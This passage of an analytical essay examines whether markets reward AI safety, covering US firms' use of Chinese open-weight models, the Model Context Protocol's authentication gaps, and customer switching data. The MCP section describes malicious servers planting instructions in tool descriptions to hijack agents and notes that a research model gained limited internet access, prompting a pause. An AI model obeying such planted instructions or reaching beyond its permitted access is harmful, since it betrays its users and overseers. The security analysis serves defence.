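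Evidence from outside the American government is more limited. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) agrees with CAISI that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of an American model released four months earlier, but that finding concerns capability, not safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports on tests by CAICT, a Chinese research institute with no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (the company that makes GLM) and rated nine of them medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". Those ratings confirm that the models had faults, but they can't show which country's models are safer because the test included no American ones.

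There is also the least evidence about Qwen, the most popular family. Versions of Qwen are the most downloaded Chinese models and include those that Airbnb uses, but CAISI's security tests concentrated on DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

### What the House investigation found

In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They already said in their announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". The resulting report, published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026), is partisan, but it contains facts about how companies use these models that companies rarely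 publish.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what investigators learned from the three companies they examined:

- **Airbnb**, the accommodation website, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash**, the food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families into use at a cost of at least $5,000 each in computing and operation.
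- **Anysphere**, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own-brand model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

The report attributes adoption to low prices, easy customisation and good performance. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The companies give similar reasons. The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who called Qwen "fast and cheap", and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who moved a company's work to a Kimi model because it performed better.

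The chairs compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs warn that removing entrenched Chinese models would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record).

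The evidence from DoorDash doesn't support such a long estimate for a single company. DoorDash thought that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Because it was under investigation, DoorDash had reason to sound flexible, and it may have underestimated the work. Even so, nothing in the three cases suggests that replacing a model would take years, as replacing equipment on cell towers did for carriers.

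Finding the models could be much harder than replacing them. A phone carrier knows which of its towers have Huawei equipment, but Cursor's customers could not tell from the name Composer 2 that it was built on a Chinese model. Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had paid no Chinese developer, so there are no invoices from one to trace. If a government wanted to remove every model derived from a faulty one from the economy, finding them all could take years, even if each replacement took weeks.

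None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Their answers to investigators contain a partial defence, since the committees accept that running models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) defends the models on cost, saying they offer 90% of the capabilities of American models at lower prices and let users customise them. It adds that American AI companies want Washington to regulate how Chinese rivals learn from American models' outputs. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

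Critics and defenders therefore mostly agree about why companies choose these models. The chairs themselves want American developers to offer cheap open-weight alternatives.

### Was safety ignored or selected against?

The Price equation can separate two explanations for the spread of less safe models. Suppose that a model's growth depends on its appeal, p, which combines price, quality and openness, and separately on its safety, z. If b is the effect of appeal on growth and c is the effect of safety, then

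**Cov(w, z) = b × Cov(p, z) + c × Var(z)**

where Var(z) measures how much safety varies between models. If buyers ignore safety, c is zero. Average safety can still fall, because the most appealing models may happen to be less safe. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market lost accuracy in this way. Selection against safety itself requires a negative c, which means that of two models with the same price, quality and openness, the less safe one spreads faster.

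For American companies, c looks close to zero. Nobody at Airbnb or DoorDash has publicly said they want a model that is easier to misuse, and a customer service assistant doesn't benefit from being one. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley interviewed, was more critical, saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. CAISI's warning about DeepSeek had no visible effect on hosted use either. Chinese models extended their lead on OpenRouter after the warning, towards the end of 2025, although many OpenRouter users may have been outside the United States or unaware of it.

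American open models provide a better test of whether users avoid safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss was widely downloaded, even though it belonged to the group of American models that did much better than DeepSeek's on safety. Lambert and Brand found that its larger version had 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect for a model of its size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of the downloads expected for theirs. Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads were less than 5% of gpt-oss's. OpenAI's fame and the models' different hardware needs may explain much of this, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that weak safeguards attract users in general.

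Some users do want fewer refusals, including hobbyists who remove them and security specialists who need help testing their own systems. For them c is negative, at least if we measure safety by refusals. They can start from any popular open-weight model, so their preferences explain little about why Qwen became popular.

The companies did address some risks. Airbnb keeps its customers' data on American servers, which protects it from a leak that customers would blame on Airbnb. But its choice of model does not prevent harm to people who have no connection with the company. Models can harm organizations that did not choose them. For example, the House committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

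That kind of harm hardly depends on market share. The attacker could have downloaded the same model even if no American company had used it. Publishing a capable model with weak safeguards creates the danger, and a company like Airbnb adds little to it by adopting the model later. Market share matters more for faults that affect a product's own users, such as an agent that follows instructions planted by a stranger.

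The correlation between appeal and weak safety comes partly from openness. Companies like open weights because they can modify them, but that also lets others remove the safeguards, whether the developer is Chinese or American. The rest is easier to change. GLM-5.2 was more capable than earlier Chinese open models and harder to hijack, so developers can improve safety without giving up quality. If c is near zero, a safer open model with the same price and performance could win these customers, but its safety would not help unless buyers, or governments through their purchasing rules, began to ask for it.

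## The Model Context Protocol: an AI standard that spread before its security was settled

A communication standard has a stronger network effect than a model. Airbnb can use Qwen whether or not any other company does, but a standard is useful only if the programs at the other end use it too. The leading such standard in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives AI applications a common way to reach outside tools and data. Its first version, from November 2024, had no rules for checking who was allowed to use a tool. Many developers were already building on the protocol when its maintainers added such rules four months later. The maintainers have revised the rules three times since.

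### What the protocol does

Suppose someone asks an assistant to look up a customer's last order in a company database. With MCP, a small program called a server gives access to the database. The assistant's application gets a list of tools from the server, with a plain-language description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the application sends the request in a standard format. The server finds the order and returns it for the model to read.

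Without a standard, 10 applications and 50 tools need 500 separate connectors, one for each pair. With a standard, each application and tool implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations. With only two applications and two tools, the total is four either way, so the saving appears only as the network grows. An eleventh application would need 50 new connectors without the standard and one implementation with it. With the standard, every tool's owner would also gain a new source of users without extra work. Each adoption therefore makes the standard more useful to others, as in Arthur's model of increasing returns.

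The same arithmetic explains the lock-in. If somebody published a safer protocol, an application that switched to it before any tools did would lose access to all 50. It could instead support both protocols. Even if every application and tool did so, the total would be 120 implementations, still far fewer than 500. A safer protocol could therefore still catch on, but the first application to support it would do the extra work and gain nothing until some tools followed.

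### How competitors came to share it

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP as a replacement for custom-built connections. Anthropic published ready-made servers for popular systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, so the protocol was useful before other companies had built anything for it.

In March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced that it would support MCP too (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). Two months later OpenAI joined the protocol's steering committee (OpenAI, *New tools and features in the Responses API*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" in a post quoted by Neowin, and by May Google had made its Gemini programming tools compatible with it (Google, 2025). Each company could then use the existing servers without having to persuade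 anyone to build new ones.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which has long overseen free software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Its board controls the budget, but MCP's existing maintainers kept control of the technical rules. The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported 10,000 active servers at the time, and 97 million monthly downloads of the official development kits, which are ready-made code for building servers and applications.

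By July 2026, MCP had more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), or close to half a billion, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. These figures come from the protocol's creator and its maintainers, and automated installations probably inflate them. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, cites an independent scan by the company Censys that found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints in May 2026. Such scans miss servers that people run on their own computers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations by October.

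The best-known alternative to MCP, Google's Agent2Agent, mostly complements it. MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent lets one agent hand work to another. Google Cloud (2025) described it this way after launching it in April 2025. Agent2Agent has spread less widely than MCP, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI companies use it. In August 2026 it moved to the same foundation as MCP (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

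Simpler methods have replaced MCP for some uses. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic now suggests using command-line programs or an application's built-in skills for many tasks on a user's own computer, and MCP mainly for reaching remote services.

### What the first version left out

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. Outsiders can't reach a local server over the network, so leaving authorisation to each developer did little harm at first. It became a serious problem when developers put servers on the internet, where anyone who finds an unprotected server can use it. Zhou and colleagues found one that its owner had meant for internal use. It let anyone search more than 5,000 records containing the names, phone numbers and addresses of customers, who had no say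 in how the company connected its database to AI.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, follows the rules through the official change logs.

| Version | Main change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation rules | |
| March 2025 | Adds OAuth 2.1, under which the user approves access and the application receives a token instead of a password | Strangers using a server |
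| June 2025 | Ties each token to the server it is for | A malicious server obtaining tokens for other services |
| November 2025 | Recommends that applications identify themselves through a file their developer publishes online | Impostors posing as trusted applications |
| July 2026 | Makes applications check which login service has answered them, and discourages automatic registration | Attackers exploiting a mix-up between login services |

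The March 2025 repair introduced a weakness by recommending automatic registration, which lets an application sign itself up with a server it has never dealt with before. This is convenient when any application may need to connect to any server, but it also lets attackers sign up. On some servers, an attacker could register their own return address. If a user then approved a misleading request, the code that grants access would go to the attacker.

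Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and allowed automatic registration. All had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had one in the registration itself. They could test only a small part of the 2,428 OAuth servers they had found, so these percentages may not hold for the rest. The protocol's maintainers formally deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but it still works, and they have not said when they will remove it.

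Authorisation also doesn't remove one of MCP's main risks. A model reads a server's descriptions and results as trusted text, so a malicious server can plant instructions in them that affect how the agent uses other, legitimate servers. Dhamsania reports a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when an agent was connected to five servers. The risk is an externality between server owners, because one owner's carelessness can harm another's users.

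Before the July revision came out, the technology company Akamai warned that the new rules would remove some old dangers but let attackers tamper with information that applications now carry from one request to the next. Akamai's report, which SC Media summarises in *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), also says that the revision leaves more of the security work to developers.

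### How many servers follow the rules

Studies so far have measured whether servers authenticate their callers, but not whether they meet the July 2026 rules. A study by Zhou and colleagues, published more than a year after OAuth entered the specification, found 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.6% had no authentication, 30.5% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed key or token. The 40.6% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the unprotected servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data.

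Padilla reports that in July 2026, 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. But the audit excluded servers that had rejected unidentified callers, and some of those it included used keys instead of OAuth. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials.

*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, a post on an engineer's blog, has the latest figure. It reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers in a directory had no authentication in December 2026 (Aleinikov, 2026). The three sources found their servers in different ways, so the rise from 40.6% to 53% doesn't show that security got worse, but they also contain no evidence that it improved.

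Of the 464 servers in Padilla's scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. This turnover could spread the newer rules quickly if new servers followed them. However, Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. Early popularity can therefore keep a server spreading after its developers have abandoned it.

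Hosting companies have been more effective. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports reaching 56 servers on Smithery, a commercial platform, and 20 elsewhere, in measurements dated to June 2025. Of the Smithery servers, 53 required authentication, compared with 10 of the others. Smithery routes all its servers through a gateway that requires a login, so developers get the protection without doing anything. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery, but the gateway is a convincing explanation for the difference. However, the login also prevents outside researchers from checking the tools for planted instructions.

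### A repair that reached the rules before the servers

Despite lock-in, the maintainers could fix the original flaw in the standard itself because they could change the rules for everybody. In July 2026 they released updated development kits in four programming languages on the same day as the new specification. If there had been 500 separate connectors instead, each owner would have had to discover and fix the same problems alone.

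The flaw survives in many deployed servers. An old server keeps working after the specification is revised, and most applications still connect to it. Padilla describes OAuth as optional under the specification, while Sohail says the June 2025 version made it mandatory for hosted servers. Either way, a new specification doesn't change a server that is already running. The maintainers now promise at least 12 months' notice before they remove a feature, which makes upgrades easier to plan but keeps outdated features in the protocol for at least another year.

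Applications are better placed to enforce the rules than the maintainers are. In the example, if all 10 applications refused to connect to unprotected servers that handle private data, the owners of the 50 tools would have to comply or lose their AI users. Browser makers put similar pressure on websites to encrypt their traffic. An application that refused alone would lose tools to its competitors, so the network effect that spread MCP would help secure it only if several large companies acted together.

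It is less clear whether weak security helped MCP win in the first place. Padilla attributes its rapid spread to how little work it takes to put an existing service behind an MCP server, and the lack of authorisation rules was part of that. But OpenAI announced its support on 26 March 2025, the date of the revision that added OAuth, and downloads roughly quadrupled in the first seven months of 2026. Stricter rules evidently didn't drive users away, perhaps because server owners could ignore them. Security seems to have neither attracted nor deterred developers, much as the safety of Chinese models neither attracted nor deterred the American companies.

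OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, also spread very quickly in early 2026 while researchers were reporting security problems with it. But its users depend less on what others use. Someone can switch from OpenClaw to another agent and keep the same email account and files, whereas a company that abandons MCP loses its connection to every tool that supports only MCP. OpenClaw's popularity is therefore better evidence of how much risk people will accept for a useful product, and MCP's of what happens once leaving has become difficult.

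MCP still has a large gap in how it handles authorisation. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026, authorisation assumes that a person with a browser is there to approve access, but the caller is increasingly an agent working alone. Many servers get around this with keys that users paste in by hand or with long-lived tokens. The problem is harder when one agent passes a job to another, because it is unclear whose permission the second agent should use (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). The maintainers have postponed the next revision from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

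## Do customers switch, and do they reward safety?

Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving MCP. A ChatGPT user can switch to a competing chatbot within a minute, and payment records show that many subscribers do cancel. But these records don't include customers' reasons, so it is much harder to tell whether anyone leaves for a safer product.

### What card payments show

The most extensive evidence comes from Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They studied anonymous US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (maker of the chatbot Grok) between January 2021 and April 2026. The full data cover 174 million consumers, but the main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 card transactions, when the card was more likely to be their main one. That leaves 82 million consumers,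 according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers were paying at least one of the four companies; 2.4% were paying OpenAI and 0.5% were paying Anthropic. Between 20% and 45% of customers, depending on the company, were still paying after a year. Switching rose around major model releases.

The data leave out company accounts and the many people who use a free version. More than six in ten American consumers used a dedicated AI platform in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms*. Someone who cancels a subscription may keep using the same chatbot through the free version or a work account, so a retention rate below 50% doesn't mean that most customers went to a competitor.

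A summary of the study by Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, gives retention at several points after a customer's first payment.

| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

Many customers who leave do so soon after signing up. OpenAI lost 23% of its new customers in the first month, but about 82% of those still paying after six months were still paying six months later, a loss of only about 3% per month.

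This helps explain why another source reports much higher retention. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses receipts from people's email. Of 40,857 Americans who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT at the end of June 2026. YipitData counted everyone subscribed on a certain day, including people who had been paying for years, while the percentages in the table are for first-time customers. YipitData also misses some cancellations, so its figure is probably a little too high.

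Customers who have stayed for six months may be harder to lose because their saved conversations and habits lock them in. Or they may be the people who liked the product, since those who didn't have already left. Payment records can't separate these explanations.

### What the figures imply for lock-in

In Arthur's model, adopters keep their first choice forever, so an early lead becomes permanent. But in card data, most people who start paying for a chatbot don't keep it for a year. About 70% of Netflix and Spotify customers in the same data stayed that long, according to Faisal.

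Egan and colleagues also built a statistical model of demand. A person might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general, or because each service is more useful alongside the other. The model uses data on the same people over time to estimate the two effects separately. The results suggest that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but have only weak preferences between providers, and that they increasingly treat the services as substitutes. People are also very sensitive to price. Faisal reports an estimate that a 10% price increase would cut demand by 46%.

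Egan and colleagues conclude that providers will have little power to raise prices unless one of them builds a model the others can't match. But their data end in April 2026, and their conclusion is about consumers who pay with their own money.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that each major launch it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, and that new models took few users from competitors. When OpenAI released a model, Claude's user base grew too. This seems to conflict with the finding that companies lose some paying customers to rivals after a release, but both can be true in a growing market, because a company can gain more new users than it loses.

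When customers can easily switch AI systems, mistakes are easier to correct, but the market also selects faster for whatever attracts customers. If people prefer a flattering chatbot, they can move to it sooner.

### Using several assistants at once

Egan and colleagues found that multihoming, or subscribing to more than one provider, was common among paying customers but had declined as providers' chatbots became more capable. Their explanation is that a second subscription adds less when every chatbot can write, search and program. This is more benign than the decline alone might suggest, since multihoming usually protects against lock-in.

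Payments also understate how many people use more than one assistant, because a person can pay for one and use another for free. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task.

YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June, about two-thirds still paid for both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5% had kept only ChatGPT. They had already chosen to try Claude, so they don't represent ChatGPT's customers in general. But their choices show that some customers will drop ChatGPT, despite its large lead, once they are also paying for a rival.

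Software developers often rely on a single model even when switching is easy. OpenRouter passes requests to many models, so developers can change models with very little work. Yet in the latest month studied in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models, and the typical application sent all its text to one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that more firms were using several models but that most concentrated on one. They interpret this as firms experimenting before settling on a favourite. They also found frequent turnover among the leading models, so a firm that relies on one model at a time isn't necessarily stuck with it.

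### Do companies switch?

The best-known figures on business customers come from Ramp, which handles expenses and company cards for American businesses. In April 2026, 34.4% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had been ahead (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026).

Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that 52% of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Together, these figures imply that about 44% of businesses on Ramp paid at least one of the two, with about 23% paying both, 12% only Anthropic and 9% only OpenAI. Many companies could therefore move work from one supplier to the other without signing a new contract.

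It is less clear how many businesses have replaced one supplier with the other. In an earlier analysis, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp found that about 4% of businesses cancelled each month, and that the rate was nearly the same for both suppliers. Ramp concluded that Anthropic's growth was not due to businesses leaving OpenAI. In May, however, Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. Some may have switched from smaller suppliers, or in the months between the two analyses.

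One supplier can also gain customers from the other when their cancellation rates are equal. If OpenAI had 1,000 customers and Anthropic had 500, a 4% rate would mean that 40 left OpenAI and 20 left Anthropic. If they all switched to the other supplier, Anthropic would gain a net 20 customers.

If 4% of business customers left each month, about 61% would remain after a year. That is higher than the consumer figures but low for business software. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a median retention of 91% for such software, though this measures revenue rather than the number of customers.

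By August OpenAI was regaining ground on Anthropic, which had taken the lead, according to Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026). Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) says that businesses were changing models because of performance, price and rules about data. Ramp's customers may not be typical of American companies, and paying a supplier doesn't show how much a company depends on it. But so far there is little sign that corporate customers are locked in to one supplier.

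### How a product can lock in a company

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the policy researcher Akash Kapur expect this to change. In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), they argued that AI laboratories can't recover their investments by selling access to models, and so will try to sell products that are harder to leave.

Their argument starts from the Bertrand paradox in economics. Suppose two firms sell the same thing and each unit costs them $1 to make. If one charges $1.50, the other can take all the customers by charging $1.49. The first then has a reason to charge $1.48, and so on until the price is close to $1. Leading AI models come close to meeting these conditions. They perform similarly and cost similar amounts to develop, and customers can compare them on public tests and switch between them with little effort.

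Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue every year to earn that back over five years at a 5% profit margin. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. Laboratories therefore need higher margins, and one way to get them is to have customers who can't easily leave.

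The product around a model may become hard to replace even if the model itself remains easy to replace. Narayanan and Kapur describe several ways this could happen.

**Stored memory and data** may discourage customers from switching. A product accumulates conversations, indexed documents and settings, and a new supplier's model would start without them, even if it were just as good. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) makes a similar argument about private users, who may have to teach a new assistant years of preferences. The paper offers this as a proposition to test and doesn't measure how many people stay for that reason.

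**Workflows.** A company may design a process, such as approving invoices, around one supplier's product, and write instructions and tests for it. If the company changes supplier, it has to rebuild and retest the process.

**Agents.** AI labs have begun to market agents as digital workers. An agent that works with every team learns things about the company that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur warn that unless the company can move that knowledge elsewhere, it effectively can't get rid of the agent.

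Long contracts and prepaid credits make it expensive for customers to leave an AI provider. Microsoft and Google can also include AI in office software that a company already buys, which makes the AI appear free.

Employees learn how to use one product, which can make switching harder, and they may forget how to do the task without it. Some users also become attached to a model's personality, as some GPT-4o users did.

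Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's safer product would save a company $20,000 a year in avoided mistakes, and that the company plans three years ahead. Switching would save it $60,000 over that period, so it should switch if moving costs $10,000 but stay if moving costs $80,000. If moving costs $80,000, the current supplier has little commercial reason to fix the mistakes, even though the customer knows about them and would pay to avoid them.

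So far this is mainly a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapur point out several obstacles. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed to create a strong network of developers. Much of the useful data sits in other companies' business software, where AI laboratories can't easily reach it. Large buyers can demand the right to take their data with them, and open standards could keep the software that coordinates agents replaceable. MCP could help because it lets a company connect a different assistant to the same tools, although it doesn't by itself move an agent's memory.

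In early 2026 Google began connecting its Gemini chatbot to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, which Lisa presents as a possible way to keep customers. Faisal reports that Google had the lowest retention of the four companies in the card study. But this is an early test, because the data end only a few months after the integration began, and integration may work mainly by keeping people on the free version.

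### Has safety helped Anthropic grow?

If customers reward safety, Anthropic should benefit more than most AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it has presented itself as focused on safety from the start. Faisal reports that Anthropic's share of consumers who pay for AI tripled between January and April 2026. It also passed OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in that period.

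Several things happened in those months that could explain the growth:

- Anthropic released Claude 4.6, a more capable model.
- It ran an advertising campaign around the Super Bowl with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", as described in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.
- It had a public dispute with the Pentagon, because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.
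- In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, meaning promises to stop development under certain conditions whatever its competitors did.

The dispute should have attracted people who wanted a company with firm limits, and the dropped commitments should have put some of them off. Sales rose anyway. The two effects might have cancelled out, or most customers might have ignored both. The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity, which can win customers who don't care about the issue.

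The timing gives some reason to doubt that the dispute started the growth. *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) uses a different set of card data and dates the turning point to around the end of 2025. In March, Anthropic's paying customers spent an average of $63, while OpenAI's spent $22. Frommer thinks Anthropic succeeded in selling Claude as a tool for making and doing things. Wanting a more ethical company would explain why someone chose Claude's basic plan, but not why they paid $100 or more for extra use.

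What people use Claude for also suggests that capability matters more than trust. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users but had 33% of coding tasks, almost as many as ChatGPT. People used it significantly more for coding than for companionship, where they reveal the most about themselves and trust should matter most.

Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% placed Claude higher, and 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini did the same. But 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. ChatGPT and Gemini did better among people who had never used them, at 54% and 60%. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who trust it may be more likely to start using it. The survey can't show which, but the low figure among non-users suggests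 that a reputation for safety doesn't draw in large numbers of people.

Specialists also disagree about whether Anthropic deserves such a reputation. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the main complaint, which is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

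It is too early to tell whether Anthropic lost any customers because of the statement, since the card study ends in April and Ramp's November update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), covers spending only up to October. The statement shows how hard it would be for an ordinary buyer to reward safety. A company can be more careful than its competitors with the products it sells and still contribute to a dangerous race, and a customer would have to decide which matters more.

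### What customers would pay for

A study could separate demand for safety from demand for capability by offering people equally capable products that differ only in safety. Zou did something similar for privacy. Participants saw six pairs of invented plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in price and in three features that Zou varied independently: whether humans review conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers include sponsored content.

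Zou estimated how much each feature changed people's choices, then divided this by the effect of a $1 increase in the monthly price. For example, human review put people off a plan about 11 times as much as an extra dollar did, so avoiding it was worth about $11 a month to them.

| Feature | Average value per month | For tasks that aren't sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
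| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

People therefore value some protections, at least when a survey describes them clearly and the payments are hypothetical. More than 80% of the participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

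Knowing an assistant's training policy predicted people's behaviour better than concern did. Those who knew it used 0.34 more privacy tools on average, such as temporary chats or deleting their history, after Zou accounted for other differences. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more. These are correlations, and people who care enough to protect themselves may also look up the policy. Still, the result fits the condition in Collina and colleagues' theorem that users must be able to tell what each provider offers.

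All three features mainly protect the person who pays. Human review can also protect other people, because a reviewer may notice that someone is planning a crime. A company that ends human review to attract privacy-minded customers could therefore make its product worse for others.

Companies have a similar preference. Nvidia, Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and Novo Nordisk restricted their use of Anthropic's most advanced models because Anthropic keeps usage logs for 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026). Such logs can help a developer detect misuse, but confidential information in them could leak. The customers acted on the risk of a leak, which they bear themselves. Airbnb similarly kept its guests' data on American servers while using a Chinese model.

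Nobody seems to have run Zou's experiment with a feature that protects only outsiders, such as how often an assistant helps a stranger plan a cyberattack. So far, there is evidence of demand for some kinds of safety that benefit the buyer, but very little evidence about demand for other kinds.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In 2026 OpenAI twice risked losing customers to less cautious competitors. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

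The commercial cost of the pauses is unknown. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). This doesn't show what the pauses cost, because they interrupted research and customers could still use ChatGPT as before. The whole market was also growing slowly, with business spending on AI up only 1.65% in October in Kharazian's data.

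Any loss of customers would more likely come later, if a new model arrived late. Since people tend to switch around releases, even a short delay could matter if a competitor released a better model in the meantime. By a rough calculation, the direct cost needn't be large. If a new model would bring in a million subscribers a month, each paying $20 a month, a 12-day delay would leave OpenAI with about 400,000 fewer subscribers. It would lose $8 million in revenue a month while the growth lasted, or about 0.2% of its current revenue. The million is an invented figure, and the estimate leaves out the cost of idle staff and computers. Business contracts could add much more to the loss.

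The pauses came after OpenAI had found problems in its own systems, so they are also a poor test of whether customers reward caution. A customer might admire the decision to stop or worry about the problems behind it. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to compare cancellation rates between customers who had heard about a pause and similar customers who hadn't.

### Why people buy what they say is moving too fast

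An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Yet many people use AI. Some economists would say that people's actions reveal their real preferences, and that the poll measures little more than a mood.

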